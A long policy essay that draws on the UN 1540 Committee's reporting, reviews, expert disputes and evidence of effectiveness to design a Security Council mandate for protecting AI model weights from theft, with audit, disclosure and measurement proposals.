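The Committee has no aid programme of its own. A government that lacks legal drafters, radiation scanners or trained customs officers sends it a request, and the Committee looks for a match among the governments and international organisations that have offered to help. In a background paper for its 2016 review, the 1540 Committee (2016) called this one of its most challenging functions. Since 2004, 59 states and two regional organisations had asked for help. Fourteen of the requests had come since the previous review, and they drew 45 positive replies:

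45 ÷ 14 ≈ 3.2 replies per request

A positive reply, however, is only an offer. Most of the replies came from international organisations, and half of the 16 organisations registered as providers had officially answered a request.

By 2022 countries had almost stopped using the service. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2023) counts no new requests that needed a match that year, after four in 2021. The experts had often come across aid programmes that nobody had told the Committee about, so governments evidently still needed help but were arranging it directly.

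States could fairly easily find help with drafting a law on weight security, but help with securing a data centre would be more sensitive, because whoever improves its defences also learns how to get past them. A government might not want American or Chinese specialists to have that knowledge. The developer whose model is in the data centre would often be the best helper, since it wants to protect its weights and already knows how they are stored.

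### What the Committee can't do

The Committee cannot inspect laboratories, visit a country uninvited, rank governments or penalise them. Its experts have no agreed mandate to contact a government unprompted, unlike those in the Council's other subsidiary bodies, according to the Stimson Center. These limits helped win votes for the resolution in 2004.

Visits have been useful within these limits. Governments invited the Committee 21 times between 2011 and the 2016 review, and its members and experts also took part in about 40 other in-country meetings, such as round tables. Some of these visits led directly to a draft report or an action plan. Countries can also volunteer to review each other, as Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan did in 2017, but only seven such peer reviews had taken place by March 2023.

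A country that ignores the reporting and review process faces no direct consequence. The Committee publishes regional averages, so outsiders who want to assess a particular country must count the empty fields in its matrix themselves. The Committee could in principle bring a bad case to the Council's attention, but it works by consensus, so a single member could block this to protect an ally.

### A mandate in instalments

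Resolution 1540 gave the Committee a two-year mandate. The Council added two more years in Resolution 1673 (2006) and three in Resolution 1810 (2008), when it also asked the Committee to consider a comprehensive review of how far states had carried out their duties. By 2011 the work would clearly take much longer, and Resolution 1977 extended the mandate by ten years, to April 2021. It also provided for up to eight experts and required one review after five years and another before the mandate ended. Resolution 2055 (2012) raised the limit to nine experts because the workload had grown.

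In Resolution 2325 (2016), the Council did not change the mandate's end date. It endorsed that year's review and, according to a United Nations (2016) summary, called for timely reports and more help for countries that needed it, including through voluntary contributions. The long mandate ran out before the next review was finished, so the Council gave the Committee ten more months in Resolution 2572 (2021) and another nine in Resolution 2622 (2022). On 30 November 2022, the day the mandate would have expired, the Council renewed it until 30 November 2032 in Resolution 2663.

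A short first mandate is an easy concession to reluctant governments, but any permanent member can use each renewal to end the committee or demand something for its vote. For a committee on AI weights, a first mandate of five years would be reasonable and would match the expiry date suggested earlier for the duties themselves. Continuity would also depend heavily on the staff, because chairs and members change often. The 1540 Committee had six chairs between 2008 and 2016, and five of the Council's ten elected members leave every year.

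### What the reviews found

The first comprehensive review included an open meeting from 30 September to 2 October 2009, the first at which all UN members could discuss with the Committee how they were carrying out the resolution. The review identified several areas where states had few measures in place, including biological weapons, means of delivery, control lists and financing. The second review, in 2016, drew 259 proposals from 111 governments, organisations and other participants. The Committee held open consultations for the third review from 31 May to 2 June 2022 and completed the review later that year.

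Nearly every state has now reported at least once, though it took a long time. The table's first two rows use Olberg's early counts, and the others use the Committee's.

| Date | States that had sent a first report | States that had not |
|---|---|---|
| October 2004 (the deadline) | 51 | 140 |
| June 2005 | 119 | 72 |
| April 2011 | 168 | 24 |
| April 2016 | 176 | 17 |
| March 2023 | 185 | 8 |

The matrices are much less complete. In 2016, they contained 30,632 of 64,076 possible measures, or 48%. The shares varied a great deal by duty and weapon:

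| Duty | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition (paragraph 2) | 61% | 74% | 62% |
| Accounting (part of paragraph 3(a)) | 69% | 50% | 27% |
| Physical protection (paragraph 3(b)) | 46% | 28% | 24% |
| Border and export controls (paragraphs 3(c) and 3(d)) | 44% | 44% | 40% |

The Committee gives one combined share for all the duties in paragraphs 3(a) and 3(b): 53% for nuclear, 40% for chemical and 27% for biological materials. The separate figures in the table come from its counts of states with a law and states with enforcement measures. For the physical protection of nuclear material, for example, 94 states had a law and 83 had enforcement:

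(94 + 83) ÷ (2 × 193) ≈ 46%

The last row combines common basic laws with rarer, more specialised controls. An export control law for nuclear items existed in 137 states, but only 77 had rules for checking end users.

The share for nuclear accounting is high largely because 179 states had accounting laws, mostly connected with their IAEA safeguards agreements. Only 108 had measures to enforce them. Biological materials have no comparable agency, and their accounting share is less than half as high. AI weights have no such agency either, so a committee on weights should expect figures closer to the biological column, at least at first.

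Changes over time are harder to interpret. Between 2011 and 2016, the Committee's count of states with laws on accounting for the production of biological materials fell from 61 to 52. The Committee attributes the overall decline in biological measures to a stricter reading of the laws, so perhaps few or none of these nine states repealed a law. The average number of measures per state for 2011 also differs between reports. It is 128 in the 2011 report and 134 in the 2016 report, which used more fields. A committee on AI weights should therefore keep its questions stable and record why each answer changed.

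The matrix also did not account for how much a country had to regulate. One region had about 500 civil nuclear facilities and another had four, but the matrix had the same fields for countries in both. The 1540 Committee suggested that considering such differences might be useful. The fictional Country C from earlier has no developer or data centre, so only two of the six duties apply to it. If it fully met those two and left the other four blank, it would score 2 ÷ 6, or 33%. If "not applicable" were a permitted answer, it would score 2 ÷ 2, or 100%.

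### The quarrel over the experts

Governments have argued for years about how independent the experts should be, and the Committee has debated whether the experts should support states, monitor what they do or evaluate them. Some governments never agreed to have inspectors, so they feel less threatened by an expert who only helps with their paperwork than by one who judges whether their laws are good enough, which is closer to an inspector's job.

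The dispute also affected proposals for more staff. According to Security Council Report's *Open Debate and Adoption of Resolution on the 1540 Comprehensive Review* (2016), members considered merging the work of the experts and the UN's disarmament office in a new non-proliferation directorate. The idea seems to have had little support. The review's recommendations were fairly general because every Council member had to accept them.

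The official reason for the next review's delay was the pandemic. The pandemic certainly disrupted the Committee's plans for 2021, but it is unlikely to explain all nineteen months of delay, because the Committee still took part in 23 virtual events that year (1540 Committee, 2022). When the Council extended the mandate in February 2022, one member voted in favour to preserve consensus but said that it still had "serious concerns" about how the Committee had worked in 2021 and 2022 (UN Security Council, 2022). The quarrels over the experts probably slowed the review too, though it is impossible to say by how much.

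In Resolution 2663, the Council kept the Group of Experts but told the Committee to review its internal guidelines on them (United Nations, 2022). This returned the argument, still unsettled, to the same fifteen governments that had failed to agree. The next comprehensive review is due before December 2027.

### The visits under Resolution 1373

The Council has given another committee a larger staff. Resolution 1373, the 2001 resolution on terrorism, also set up a committee of all the Council's members, which at first relied on written reports. Governments grew tired of answering its questions, and the committee could learn little from written answers about what happened in practice, at border posts for example. In March 2004, a month before adopting Resolution 1540, the Council created the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate, which has about 40 staff, to support the committee.

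The directorate visits countries to assess them. Its teams often include specialists from bodies such as Interpol and the World Customs Organization. They meet the ministries, police, prosecutors and border agencies, and sometimes visit an airport or border crossing. Afterwards, the government receives a report with recommendations and can discuss what help it needs. The directorate has visited more than 100 countries since 2005.

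Visits improve on a matrix because a visitor can ask a customs officer to show how she checks a container. But the directorate needs the government's consent to visit, and most of its country reports are not public. A government that ignores the advice suffers little embarrassment. For AI weight security, confidentiality would be an advantage, and the lack of pressure would matter less in countries that already wanted to improve.

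### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force applies more pressure than the 1540 Committee, although the Security Council gives it no powers. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about 40 members, and regional partner bodies apply its standards to some 200 countries and territories.

Under the Financial Action Task Force's system, officials from other countries evaluate each country in turn. They grade its laws against 40 recommendations and separately grade 11 outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers. The Task Force publishes the results. If a country has serious weaknesses and is slow to fix them, the Task Force may put it on a public "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, or in the worst cases on a blacklist. Banks then check payments to and from the country more closely, which makes business there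 slower and more expensive. Pakistan, for example, was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022 and passed a series of laws to get off it.

The 1540 matrices contain weak evidence that outside evaluation leads states to pass laws. Between 2011 and 2016, the number of states with measures against financing illicit trade in nuclear items rose from 33 to 109, while the number with controls on brokers of such items fell from 74 to 65. The Financial Action Task Force evaluates countries on their financial laws, but nobody puts similar pressure on them over brokers. The evidence is weak because most of the financial measures were general laws on terrorist financing and money laundering, and the experts may have changed how they counted measures.

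Many governments resent the Task Force, because a small group of mostly rich countries wrote rules that everyone else has to follow. A peer review of weight security would attract the same complaint. It would also need a way to put pressure on listed countries, as banks do for the Task Force. The export licensing suggested earlier could do this, and so could developers that refused to keep copies of their models in a listed country. Either would hurt countries with large data centres, which is roughly where the pressure should fall, but make no difference to countries without any.

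The United States and China belong to the Task Force, so they have already accepted published evaluations in one sensitive area. They would not let each other's officials study their developers' defences, but they might accept evaluations that focused on laws and regulators.

### Choosing how the committee would decide

A committee on AI weights made up of the Council's fifteen members would have political authority. But if it decided by consensus, as the 1540 Committee does, any member could block a matrix, a trip or a sentence in a review, or keep an outdated computing threshold in force for years.

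The resolution could instead let the staff do routine work, such as publishing a country's matrix or accepting its invitation, after 30 days unless nine members objected. The World Trade Organization goes further, adopting a panel's ruling unless all its members agree to reject it. New thresholds could pass with nine votes in favour and no veto. The permanent members would probably insist on consensus before the committee criticised a named country, but this would do limited damage if the facts were already public.

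The resolution itself should state that the expert staff may contact any government, draft assessments and sign them under their own names. Some governments would find that hard to accept, but it is better to argue about it once, before the vote, than to have the committee argue about it at every renewal.

### Finding the experts

Nine experts sharing the 1540 matrices of 2016 would have had about 7,100 fields each:

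64,076 ÷ 9 ≈ 7,120

A form with one question for each of the six duties discussed earlier would produce only 1,158 answers from all 193 UN member states, so two or three lawyers could probably do the legal work.

The technical work would be harder to staff, because the committee would need people who had defended large data centres or been hired to break into them, and AI companies can pay such people much more than the UN does. Nationality would also cause trouble, since China would worry about American experts and the United States about Chinese ones. Experts from other countries would worry both governments less, but fewer of them would have worked on frontier AI systems. The committee could keep a small permanent staff and borrow specialists for particular jobs. It could also let each government reject a limited number of specialists, and bar anyone from assessing a recent employer.

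Technical staff would also have to resist pressure to accept standards that vary widely between countries. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 at the Crossroads* (Kraig 2009) reports that speakers at an event held alongside the first review thought universal standards would be rigid and unfair, and preferred criteria suited to local conditions. Local criteria make sense for training customs officers but, as noted earlier, not for data centres that hold copies of the same weights.

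### Visiting regulators and auditing companies

A visiting team could learn a lot without entering a data centre. It could spend a few days with the national regulator and ask how many inspectors the regulator has, when they last visited a developer and what they did after a company failed a test. The answers would show whether anyone enforces the law, and would be of little use to a thief. Visits could be voluntary at first, with a public list of the countries that had invited a team.

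The numbers are manageable. At the 1540 Committee's pace of 21 visits in about five years, visiting all 193 countries would take some 46 years. But if 20 countries held covered weights, the same pace would cover them in under five:

20 ÷ (21 ÷ 5) ≈ 4.8 years

Independent auditors, from private firms or the government, would check the companies, mainly by staging the attempted thefts described earlier. A company might hire an auditor who is easy to satisfy, so the regulator should choose the auditor from an approved list, charge the company for the work, and change auditors every few years. The United States and China would almost certainly each use auditors from their own country, so each would have to take some of the other's results on trust.

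Repeating a sample of the audits would make cheating riskier. Suppose auditors approve 20 sites a year and two of the approvals are wrong. If a second team repeats five of the audits and never misses a mistake, its chance of picking at least one of the two bad sites is:

1 − (15 × 14) ÷ (20 × 19) ≈ 45%

If the same thing happened three years in a row, the chance of catching at least one mistake would be about 83%. In practice it would be lower, because the second team would sometimes miss the same flaw.

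### Keeping reports from helping thieves

The 1540 Committee posts national reports on its website with the consent of the reporting government. Publishing them is usually safe, because describing a law that requires guards at a nuclear plant doesn't reveal when the guards change shifts. A report on AI weight security could easily reveal more, especially if officials wanted to show how thorough they had been.

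One sentence in a public report could help a thief get past a good defence. Suppose a report reveals that a company's alarm goes off when any system sends out more than 20 gigabytes a day above normal. A thief who has compressed a model to 500 gigabytes can then send 19 gigabytes a day and finish in about 26 days without setting it off. Without knowing the limit, the thief might use all of a 10-megabit-per-second connection, which would trigger the alarm in under five hours.

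Different kinds of information need different treatment:

| Information | Value to a thief | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|
| Laws, penalties, name of the regulator | Very little | Everyone |
| Whether this year's audits took place | Some, if they are late | The committee at once, the public after a delay |
| Number and location of sites | Helps to choose a target | The regulator, and visiting experts who read it there |
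| Alarm limits and response times | Helps to avoid detection | The company, its auditor and the regulator |
| Flaws that nobody has fixed | A way in | The company, its auditor and the few officials who must see that it fixes them |

If governments sent the committee a confidential annex, the usual diplomatic solution, every permanent member would still see it because each has a seat on the committee. Some of those members have intelligence services that would be among the most capable of stealing model weights. An annex listing an American developer's weaknesses would go straight to China and Russia, and the United States would receive theirs. The annex would not be safe on the UN's own computers either. In 2019, intruders broke into dozens of servers at UN offices in Geneva and Vienna.

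A confidential annex should therefore contain only information that would do little harm if it leaked, such as how many audits are overdue. Restricting the annex to the experts would reduce the risk of a leak but not remove it. The experts should view anything more sensitive where it is held. They could read a file in the regulator's office, ask questions and leave without a copy. Similarly, the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lets a government ask inspectors to examine especially sensitive plant designs on its own premises. IAEA teams also review a country's physical protection when it invites them, and keep their reports confidential.

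Most countries would see even less than the experts. They could rely on an attested audit, in which the auditor signs a short statement of the result without revealing how the defences work. SOC 2 evaluations already work similarly: companies show the detailed report to customers who agree to keep it confidential, and can publish a much shorter version, called SOC 3.

For weights, the statement could give the date of the test, the kind of attacker the testers imitated, how long they had, whether they obtained a usable copy, and whether the company had fixed every serious flaw by the deadline. The auditor would keep the full report and give the regulator its hash. If someone later stole the weights, investigators could demand the report and use the hash to check that nobody had rewritten it. They could not tell from the hash whether the auditor had been careless or dishonest, which is another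 reason to repeat some of the audits.

> *Illustrative clause (author's own wording):* Each State in which anyone lawfully holds covered weights shall report every year, for each holder, whether an approved auditor has tested its defences and whether the holder has fixed all serious flaws on time. No State need disclose the location of weights, the design of their defences or any flaw not yet fixed.

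Even these short statements could help a thief, because a missing statement would suggest that a site has weak security. Leaving out the company's name wouldn't conceal its identity in a country with only one developer. But if the committee never published failures, it would lose nearly all its influence over governments that didn't cooperate.

A delay would solve much of this problem. The committee could first warn the government privately and give it, say, 90 days to have the flaws fixed or the weights moved out of the country. It would also privately tell developers and exporting governments, so they could stop sending new copies. The committee would publish the country's name only after the deadline. If the weights had been moved by then, a thief who read the list would find little to steal, and the country would have a reason to pass the law to get them back. This method would fail if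 a country refused to move weights belonging to its own developer. The committee would then have to choose between embarrassing the government and protecting the weights.

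## Judging whether the mandate reduces the risk

If 150 governments passed the required laws within five years of the Council adopting a weight mandate, that would be an achievement, but it wouldn't prove that weights had become harder to steal or that thieves had stolen fewer. A reviewer can measure the laws passed, security in practice, and thefts or attacks prevented, and good results on one don't guarantee good results on the others. A country may pass a law that applies to nobody there. A company may obey a good law and still have a flaw that an intruder finds. A company with no known thefts may be well guarded, lucky, or unaware that someone has copied its files.

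For Resolution 1540, there is plenty of evidence about laws, some about practice and very little about prevention.

### Counting the laws

The 1540 Committee's 2022 review put worldwide implementation at 56%. The Stimson Center points out that this figure counts only filled fields in the matrices and doesn't measure how thorough or effective the recorded laws are.

Fewer states appear to have adequate laws when the laws are judged more strictly. In *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024*, Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2024) scored 200 countries and territories on 104 indicators of how well they control trade in goods that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. They used the 1540 matrices but generally checked the entries on legislation against the laws themselves. Countries earned 63% of the available points for legislation. Only 76 had an export control law that covered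 nuclear and nuclear-related dual-use goods as fully as the index required, whereas the Committee had counted 137 states with a nuclear export control law in 2016. The two counts define an adequate law differently, so the lower number does not mean that states repealed laws.

Even governments that agree on a rule can apply it differently. *Beyond Economics and Security* (Pryor, 2016) describes how the 41 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement decided unanimously in December 2013 to control exports of surveillance systems. The European Union put the controls into force in 2014 with little controversy. In the United States, Google, Microsoft and others objected that the proposed rules would hamper security research, and in 2016 the government said it would ask the other members to drop the controls. Pryor also compared American, British and Japanese exports of sensitive technology to China and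 found that the three allies differed even on the same technologies. AI weights are also intangible and commercially valuable, so governments with identical export laws would probably license them quite differently.

### Measuring practice from outside

In 2007, Weiner and colleagues urged the 1540 Committee to go beyond checking whether governments had the necessary legal powers and assess what they did with them. The Committee has no mandate to do this thoroughly, so most of the evidence comes from private indices.

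In the Peddling Peril Index, countries earned 63% of the available points for legislation, 42% for enforcement, and 30% for their ability to stop the financing of proliferation. The gap between legislation and enforcement fits the complaint that many laws go unused. But points in the two categories are not equivalent, and enforcement points may be harder to earn.

The index also depends heavily on how its authors weight the categories. Enforcement and financing each carry 400 of the 1,300 points, legislation and the ability to monitor trade carry 200 each, and international commitments carry 100. The average country scored 579:

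579 ÷ 1,300 ≈ 45%

If all five categories counted equally, the average would be:

(58 + 63 + 54 + 42 + 30) ÷ 5 ≈ 49%

Changing the index's weights would therefore move the average by about five percentage points, twice as much as the improvement between the 2021 and 2023 editions. That improvement is still useful evidence, because Albright and colleagues also found that scores rose on the 99 indicators that were the same in both editions. They interviewed experts with direct knowledge of over 60 countries, but did not send anyone to inspect ports or customs offices.

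The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, publishes an index that is closer to the duty of physical protection. The sixth edition, *Falling Short in a Dangerous World* (2023), covers both the theft of nuclear materials and the sabotage of nuclear facilities. The median overall score of countries with weapons-usable material fell by 2.5 points from the previous edition, the first fall NTI had recorded. Over the same period, according to NTI, 39 countries in the Global South made significant improvements in carrying out Resolution 1540, but none of them had weapons-usable material to steal.

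This contrast shows that averages can mislead. It doesn't prove that nuclear guards became careless, because the overall scores also include treaty commitments and the political risks a country faces. NTI relies on public information, such as laws, news reports and interviews, and lets countries with materials or facilities comment on draft results. Its scores may therefore miss improvements that a government keeps secret and give too much credit for published rules that a government ignores. NTI explains that the 2026 edition, *Agenda for a New Era of Leadership*, gives extra credit for rules that require regular security testing, but these rules don't show how well sites perform when tested. In announcing the edition, NTI said that nuclear security risks are outpacing the world's readiness to manage them.

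Conroy (2016), in *Keeping Up with the Neighbors*, a student paper at the US Air War College, used NTI's scores for about 180 countries in 2012 and 2014 to study what kind of country scores well. He measured the rule of law by the share of a country's money that people keep in savings and similar deposits rather than in cash or current accounts, since people who trust the courts need less cash. He estimated that a country where this share was 20 percentage points higher would score about 2.6 points higher on NTI's 100-point index. He found no statistically significant link between this share and the part of the index that covers Resolution 1540.

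Conroy estimates that his money measure, over its full range from 0% to 100%, has an effect of 13.1 points on the whole index. His 95% confidence interval for the effect on the 1540 score runs from −7.5 to 16.4, so that effect could be just as large. These results therefore don't support the conclusion that carrying out 1540 is a formality unrelated to good government.

Conroy also found that countries score much like their neighbours. But he calculated his regional averages from the same scores he was trying to explain, so countries' scores will rise roughly point for point with those averages whether or not neighbours influence each other.

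### Thefts, seizures and attacks

Because proliferation is secret, researchers often study something easier to observe. In a study for the US State Department, for example, Jones and Karreth (2010) examined whether trade controls hold back trade and economic growth. Such research helps estimate a law's economic cost, but doesn't show whether the law stops smugglers.

The IAEA's database of lost and stolen nuclear and other radioactive material has recorded more than 4,000 incidents since 1993, roughly 350 of them connected with trafficking or malicious use. Most incidents involve material that can't be made into a nuclear bomb. Reporting is voluntary, so a rise in recorded incidents may mean that there are more thefts or that governments are reporting more of them.

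Police seized small amounts of highly enriched uranium in Georgia in 2006 and 2010, and in Moldova in 2011. Each seizure was a success for the police, but it also meant that whoever was guarding the uranium had failed. In cases like these, the owner has rarely reported the loss before the police found the material, so the number of seizures does not show how much thieves took or how much is still missing.

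Starks (2024), in *Investigating 21st Century Proliferation Pathways*, assembled over 800 cases of illegal exports of military, dual-use and commercial technology between 2007 and 2022. All of them came from American government documents, because other governments publish few details. The United States ranks second out of 200 for its export controls in the Peddling Peril Index, so its long list of violations probably reflects active prosecution more than unusually weak controls. Researchers see only the cases that authorities discover and can't tell how representative they are, a problem Starks compares to counting victims of human trafficking. He found mixed evidence that countries belonging to more export control groups were more likely to receive illegal dual-use goods. If the link is real, it may be because smugglers prefer countries with advanced industries, which are also the most likely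 to join these groups.

There is no confirmed case of a terrorist group obtaining a nuclear weapon before or after the resolution was adopted in 2004, so the record doesn't show whether it reduced that risk. The resolution more clearly failed to keep chemical weapons from such groups. Insurgents in Iraq set off truck bombs containing chlorine in 2006 and 2007. Investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons concluded that Islamic State used sulphur mustard in the Syrian towns of Marea in 2015 and Umm Hawsh in 2016.

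These attacks show that Resolution 1540 did not keep chemical weapons from all non-state actors. They are weaker evidence that its controls do not work, because Islamic State governed large parts of Iraq and Syria at the time, and inspectors from Baghdad or Damascus could not visit laboratories there. Chlorine also has so many ordinary uses that no government could secure all of it. A weight mandate would have the same weakness in territory that no cooperative government controls, where a group with enough chips and electricity could run a stolen model.

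### Separating 1540 from everything else

Malaysia shows how hard it is to credit any one measure. A Malaysian factory had made centrifuge parts for the Khan network, and the country now ranks 40th in the Peddling Peril Index. Its lower house passed a Strategic Trade Act in April 2010, six years after the Council adopted Resolution 1540. The first Nuclear Security Summit took place in Washington that same month, and the United States had been pressing Malaysia to tighten its controls. The resolution created a legal obligation, the summit a deadline, and American pressure a reason to act. There is no way to test whether the act would still have passed if one of the three had been absent.

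Other governments were under similar influences. The weapons treaties had their own requirements, and the United States had been paying for better locks, guards and detectors at foreign nuclear sites since the 1990s. Arnold and Salisbury argue in *Going it Alone* that the United States also increasingly pursued traffickers in other countries, partly because those countries carried out 1540 so unevenly. This disrupted smuggling networks but gave governments less incentive to enforce the resolution themselves. If illegal trade fell, American prosecutions might explain more of the decline than the laws that 1540 required.

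Prosperous, stable countries are also likely to have good laws and good security, whatever the Council does. For countries with nuclear facilities, NTI reports a correlation of +0.76 between overall performance and its score for risk environment, which covers political stability, corruption and similar conditions. Some of this correlation may arise because the risk environment score is itself one of the categories in NTI's rankings.

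Resolution 1540 was in force during and after the four nuclear security summits that world leaders held between 2010 and 2016, so comparing the two periods gives a rough test of its effect. The Arms Control Association's *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* cites the 2020 and 2023 editions of NTI's index as evidence that progress declined markedly after the summits. *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment* (Roecker 2025) judges that attention to nuclear security is at its lowest point in decades. Both depend on NTI, where Roecker is a vice president, so neither independently confirms its findings. The pandemic and worsening relations with Russia also hindered progress. Still, because the resolution was in force the whole time, it can't by itself explain why progress was faster during the summits. Leaders' attention probably mattered a good deal.

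One of the surest security gains came from removing all weapons-usable nuclear material from some countries, which left nothing there to steal. Resolution 1540 doesn't require this. The number of countries with at least a kilogram of the material fell from about 30 in 2012 to 25 in 2014, by Conroy's count, and NTI now lists 22. Summit pledges and American removal programmes brought about much of this decline.

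The Stimson Center credits the resolution with plugging a gap in international law, and the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening UNSCR 1540* values it as a universal baseline. Both are right about the law. Critics who see mostly paperwork are right that a completed matrix doesn't stop a smuggler, but they underrate what paperwork can do. A prosecutor needs a law before charging a broker, and the Stimson Center notes that preparing a report makes ministries coordinate. The evidence supports the claim that 1540 helped spread laws and probably improved enforcement in some countries. It does not support any estimate of how many attacks the resolution prevented, including zero.

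### Indicators for weights

Reviewers of a weight security mandate could rely more on direct tests and less on documents than those who study 1540. Testers can try to steal a model's weights without endangering anyone, whereas a test that removed real plutonium from a facility would be dangerous.

| Indicator | How it can mislead | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of holders covered by a law in force | Nobody may enforce the law | Count inspections and penalties |
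| Share of intrusion tests in which testers obtained a usable copy | The developer may have chosen weak testers or put its worst systems off limits | Let the regulator choose the testers and the targets |
| Share of staged copies that the holder noticed and reported | Staff may know that a test is coming | Stage them without warning |
| Confirmed copies outside authorised hands | Most thefts may go unnoticed or unreported | Estimate how many thefts holders miss |

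The indicator for laws should count how many holders of AI weights the laws cover, rather than how many countries have passed one. If 160 of the UN's 193 members had passed a law, the mandate would look 83% complete. But if six of the ten leading developers were in countries without one, the laws would cover only 40% of the companies whose weights are most worth stealing.

Intrusion tests are harder to compare from year to year because attackers' tools improve. Suppose testers obtain a usable copy of the weights at three sites out of ten in both 2028 and 2029. Security may not have changed, or it may have improved as fast as the attacks. To tell which, the 2029 testers should first repeat the 2028 methods and then try new ones. NTI does something similar when it changes its criteria and recalculates old scores. Even where testers fail, a foreign intelligence service might succeed, because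 it may have months to work, bribed employees and unknown software flaws to exploit.

Recorded thefts can rise because a mandate is working. In a hypothetical example, thieves copy covered weights ten times a year and companies report two of the thefts. A new law then cuts thefts to five a year and makes companies look harder for them, so they report four. The official count has doubled even though the actual number has halved, and a government that judged the law by that count might repeal it.

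Staged thefts could help to correct this. The regulator's testers would copy a decoy file as large as the real weights and wait to see whether the company noticed and reported it. If companies caught 12 of 20 such copies, they would be missing about 40%. A reviewer who knew of three real thefts could then estimate the total:

3 ÷ 0.6 = 5

The true figure might well be higher, because a skilled thief is harder to catch than a tester who has only a few weeks. With so few cases, chance would also affect the figure a lot. Companies that feared punishment might still hide a real theft, so the law should penalise concealing a theft more heavily than suffering one.

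Thefts could fall without reducing the number of dangerous people who have capable models. Would-be thieves might turn to distillation instead, or wait for an equally good open-weight model. For each confirmed theft, reviewers should therefore record how long it took before anyone could download a comparable model. Counting attacks made with stolen models would be even less reliable than counting thefts, because investigators can rarely tell which model was used to write a piece of malicious code.

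### Ten developers and a quiet year

A simple calculation makes it clear why a year without thefts is weak evidence. All the inputs here are invented. Suppose that ten developers each face a 5% chance of theft every year and that their risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them loses its weights is:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

If better security cut each developer's risk to 1%, the chance would be:

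1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10%

The improvement is large, but even at the higher risk, six years out of ten would pass without a theft. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking it equally likely that the mandate has achieved the lower risk or changed nothing. After one quiet year, the chance that it has changed nothing is still:

60 ÷ (60 + 90) = 40%

After five years with no known thefts, the figure falls to about 11% if every theft is discovered, but only to about 27% if half go undetected. The five-year term suggested earlier for a mandate would therefore end before anyone could be sure from the theft record whether the mandate had worked.

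Intrusion tests can provide an answer sooner because they produce more events to count. Suppose testers could copy the weights at half of all sites if the mandate had changed nothing, but at only one in ten if it had worked. If they attack ten sites, the chance that they succeed at no more than one is about 1% in the first case and about 74% in the second. One round of tests would then be more informative than five quiet years, provided the tests resembled real attacks.

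The calculation also explains why the weakest holder matters so much. Suppose that nine developers face a yearly risk of 1% and the tenth faces 20%. The average is only 2.9%, but the chance of at least one theft is:

1 − 0.99^9 × 0.80 ≈ 27%

If the nine careful developers became impossible to rob, the chance of a theft would still be 20%. If they changed nothing and the tenth cut its risk to 5%, the chance would fall to about 13%. Money is therefore better spent on the tenth developer. A review should publish the share of holders that failed their tests as well as the average result, and regulators should visit the worst performers first. The same arithmetic applies to data centres that hold copies for others, and there may be many more of those than developers.

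In practice, the developers' risks are linked. Several may use the same cloud company or the same flawed software, so one break-in could expose them all. In the extreme case, either all ten developers lose their weights in a given year or none do, and a 5% risk means a 5% chance of ten thefts and a 95% chance of none. The expected number of thefts is still 0.5 a year, but a year without thefts is even weaker evidence that the mandate reduces the risk. Reviewers should therefore ask which suppliers the developers share, and test those too.

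### Finding out what the mandate changed

Developers would probably improve their security without a mandate, because they worry about rivals and criminals and, in Europe, must obey a law. A reviewer who only compared the mandate's first year with its fifth would credit the Council with all of that progress. Resolution 1540 had no measurements of security from before its adoption. For weights, the tests should begin as soon as a mandate looks likely, even if only a few developers agree to take part.

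Regulators could learn more by choosing at random which sites to inspect first. They could not visit every data centre in the first year anyway. Suppose 40 data centres hold covered weights and a lottery selects 20 for early inspection. At the end of the year, testers attack all 40 and obtain a copy of the weights at 5 of the inspected sites and 12 of the others. Luck alone would produce a difference at least that large in favour of the inspected sites less than one time in 30, so the inspections probably helped.

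An inspection lottery would have to avoid leaving an obviously dangerous site until the second year. Companies that run several data centres might also fix all of them after one bad inspection, and because the uninspected sites would improve too, the inspections would look less useful than they were. The lottery would measure only the effect of inspecting. No lottery could measure the effect of the resolution, because a Council mandate would bind every country on the same day.
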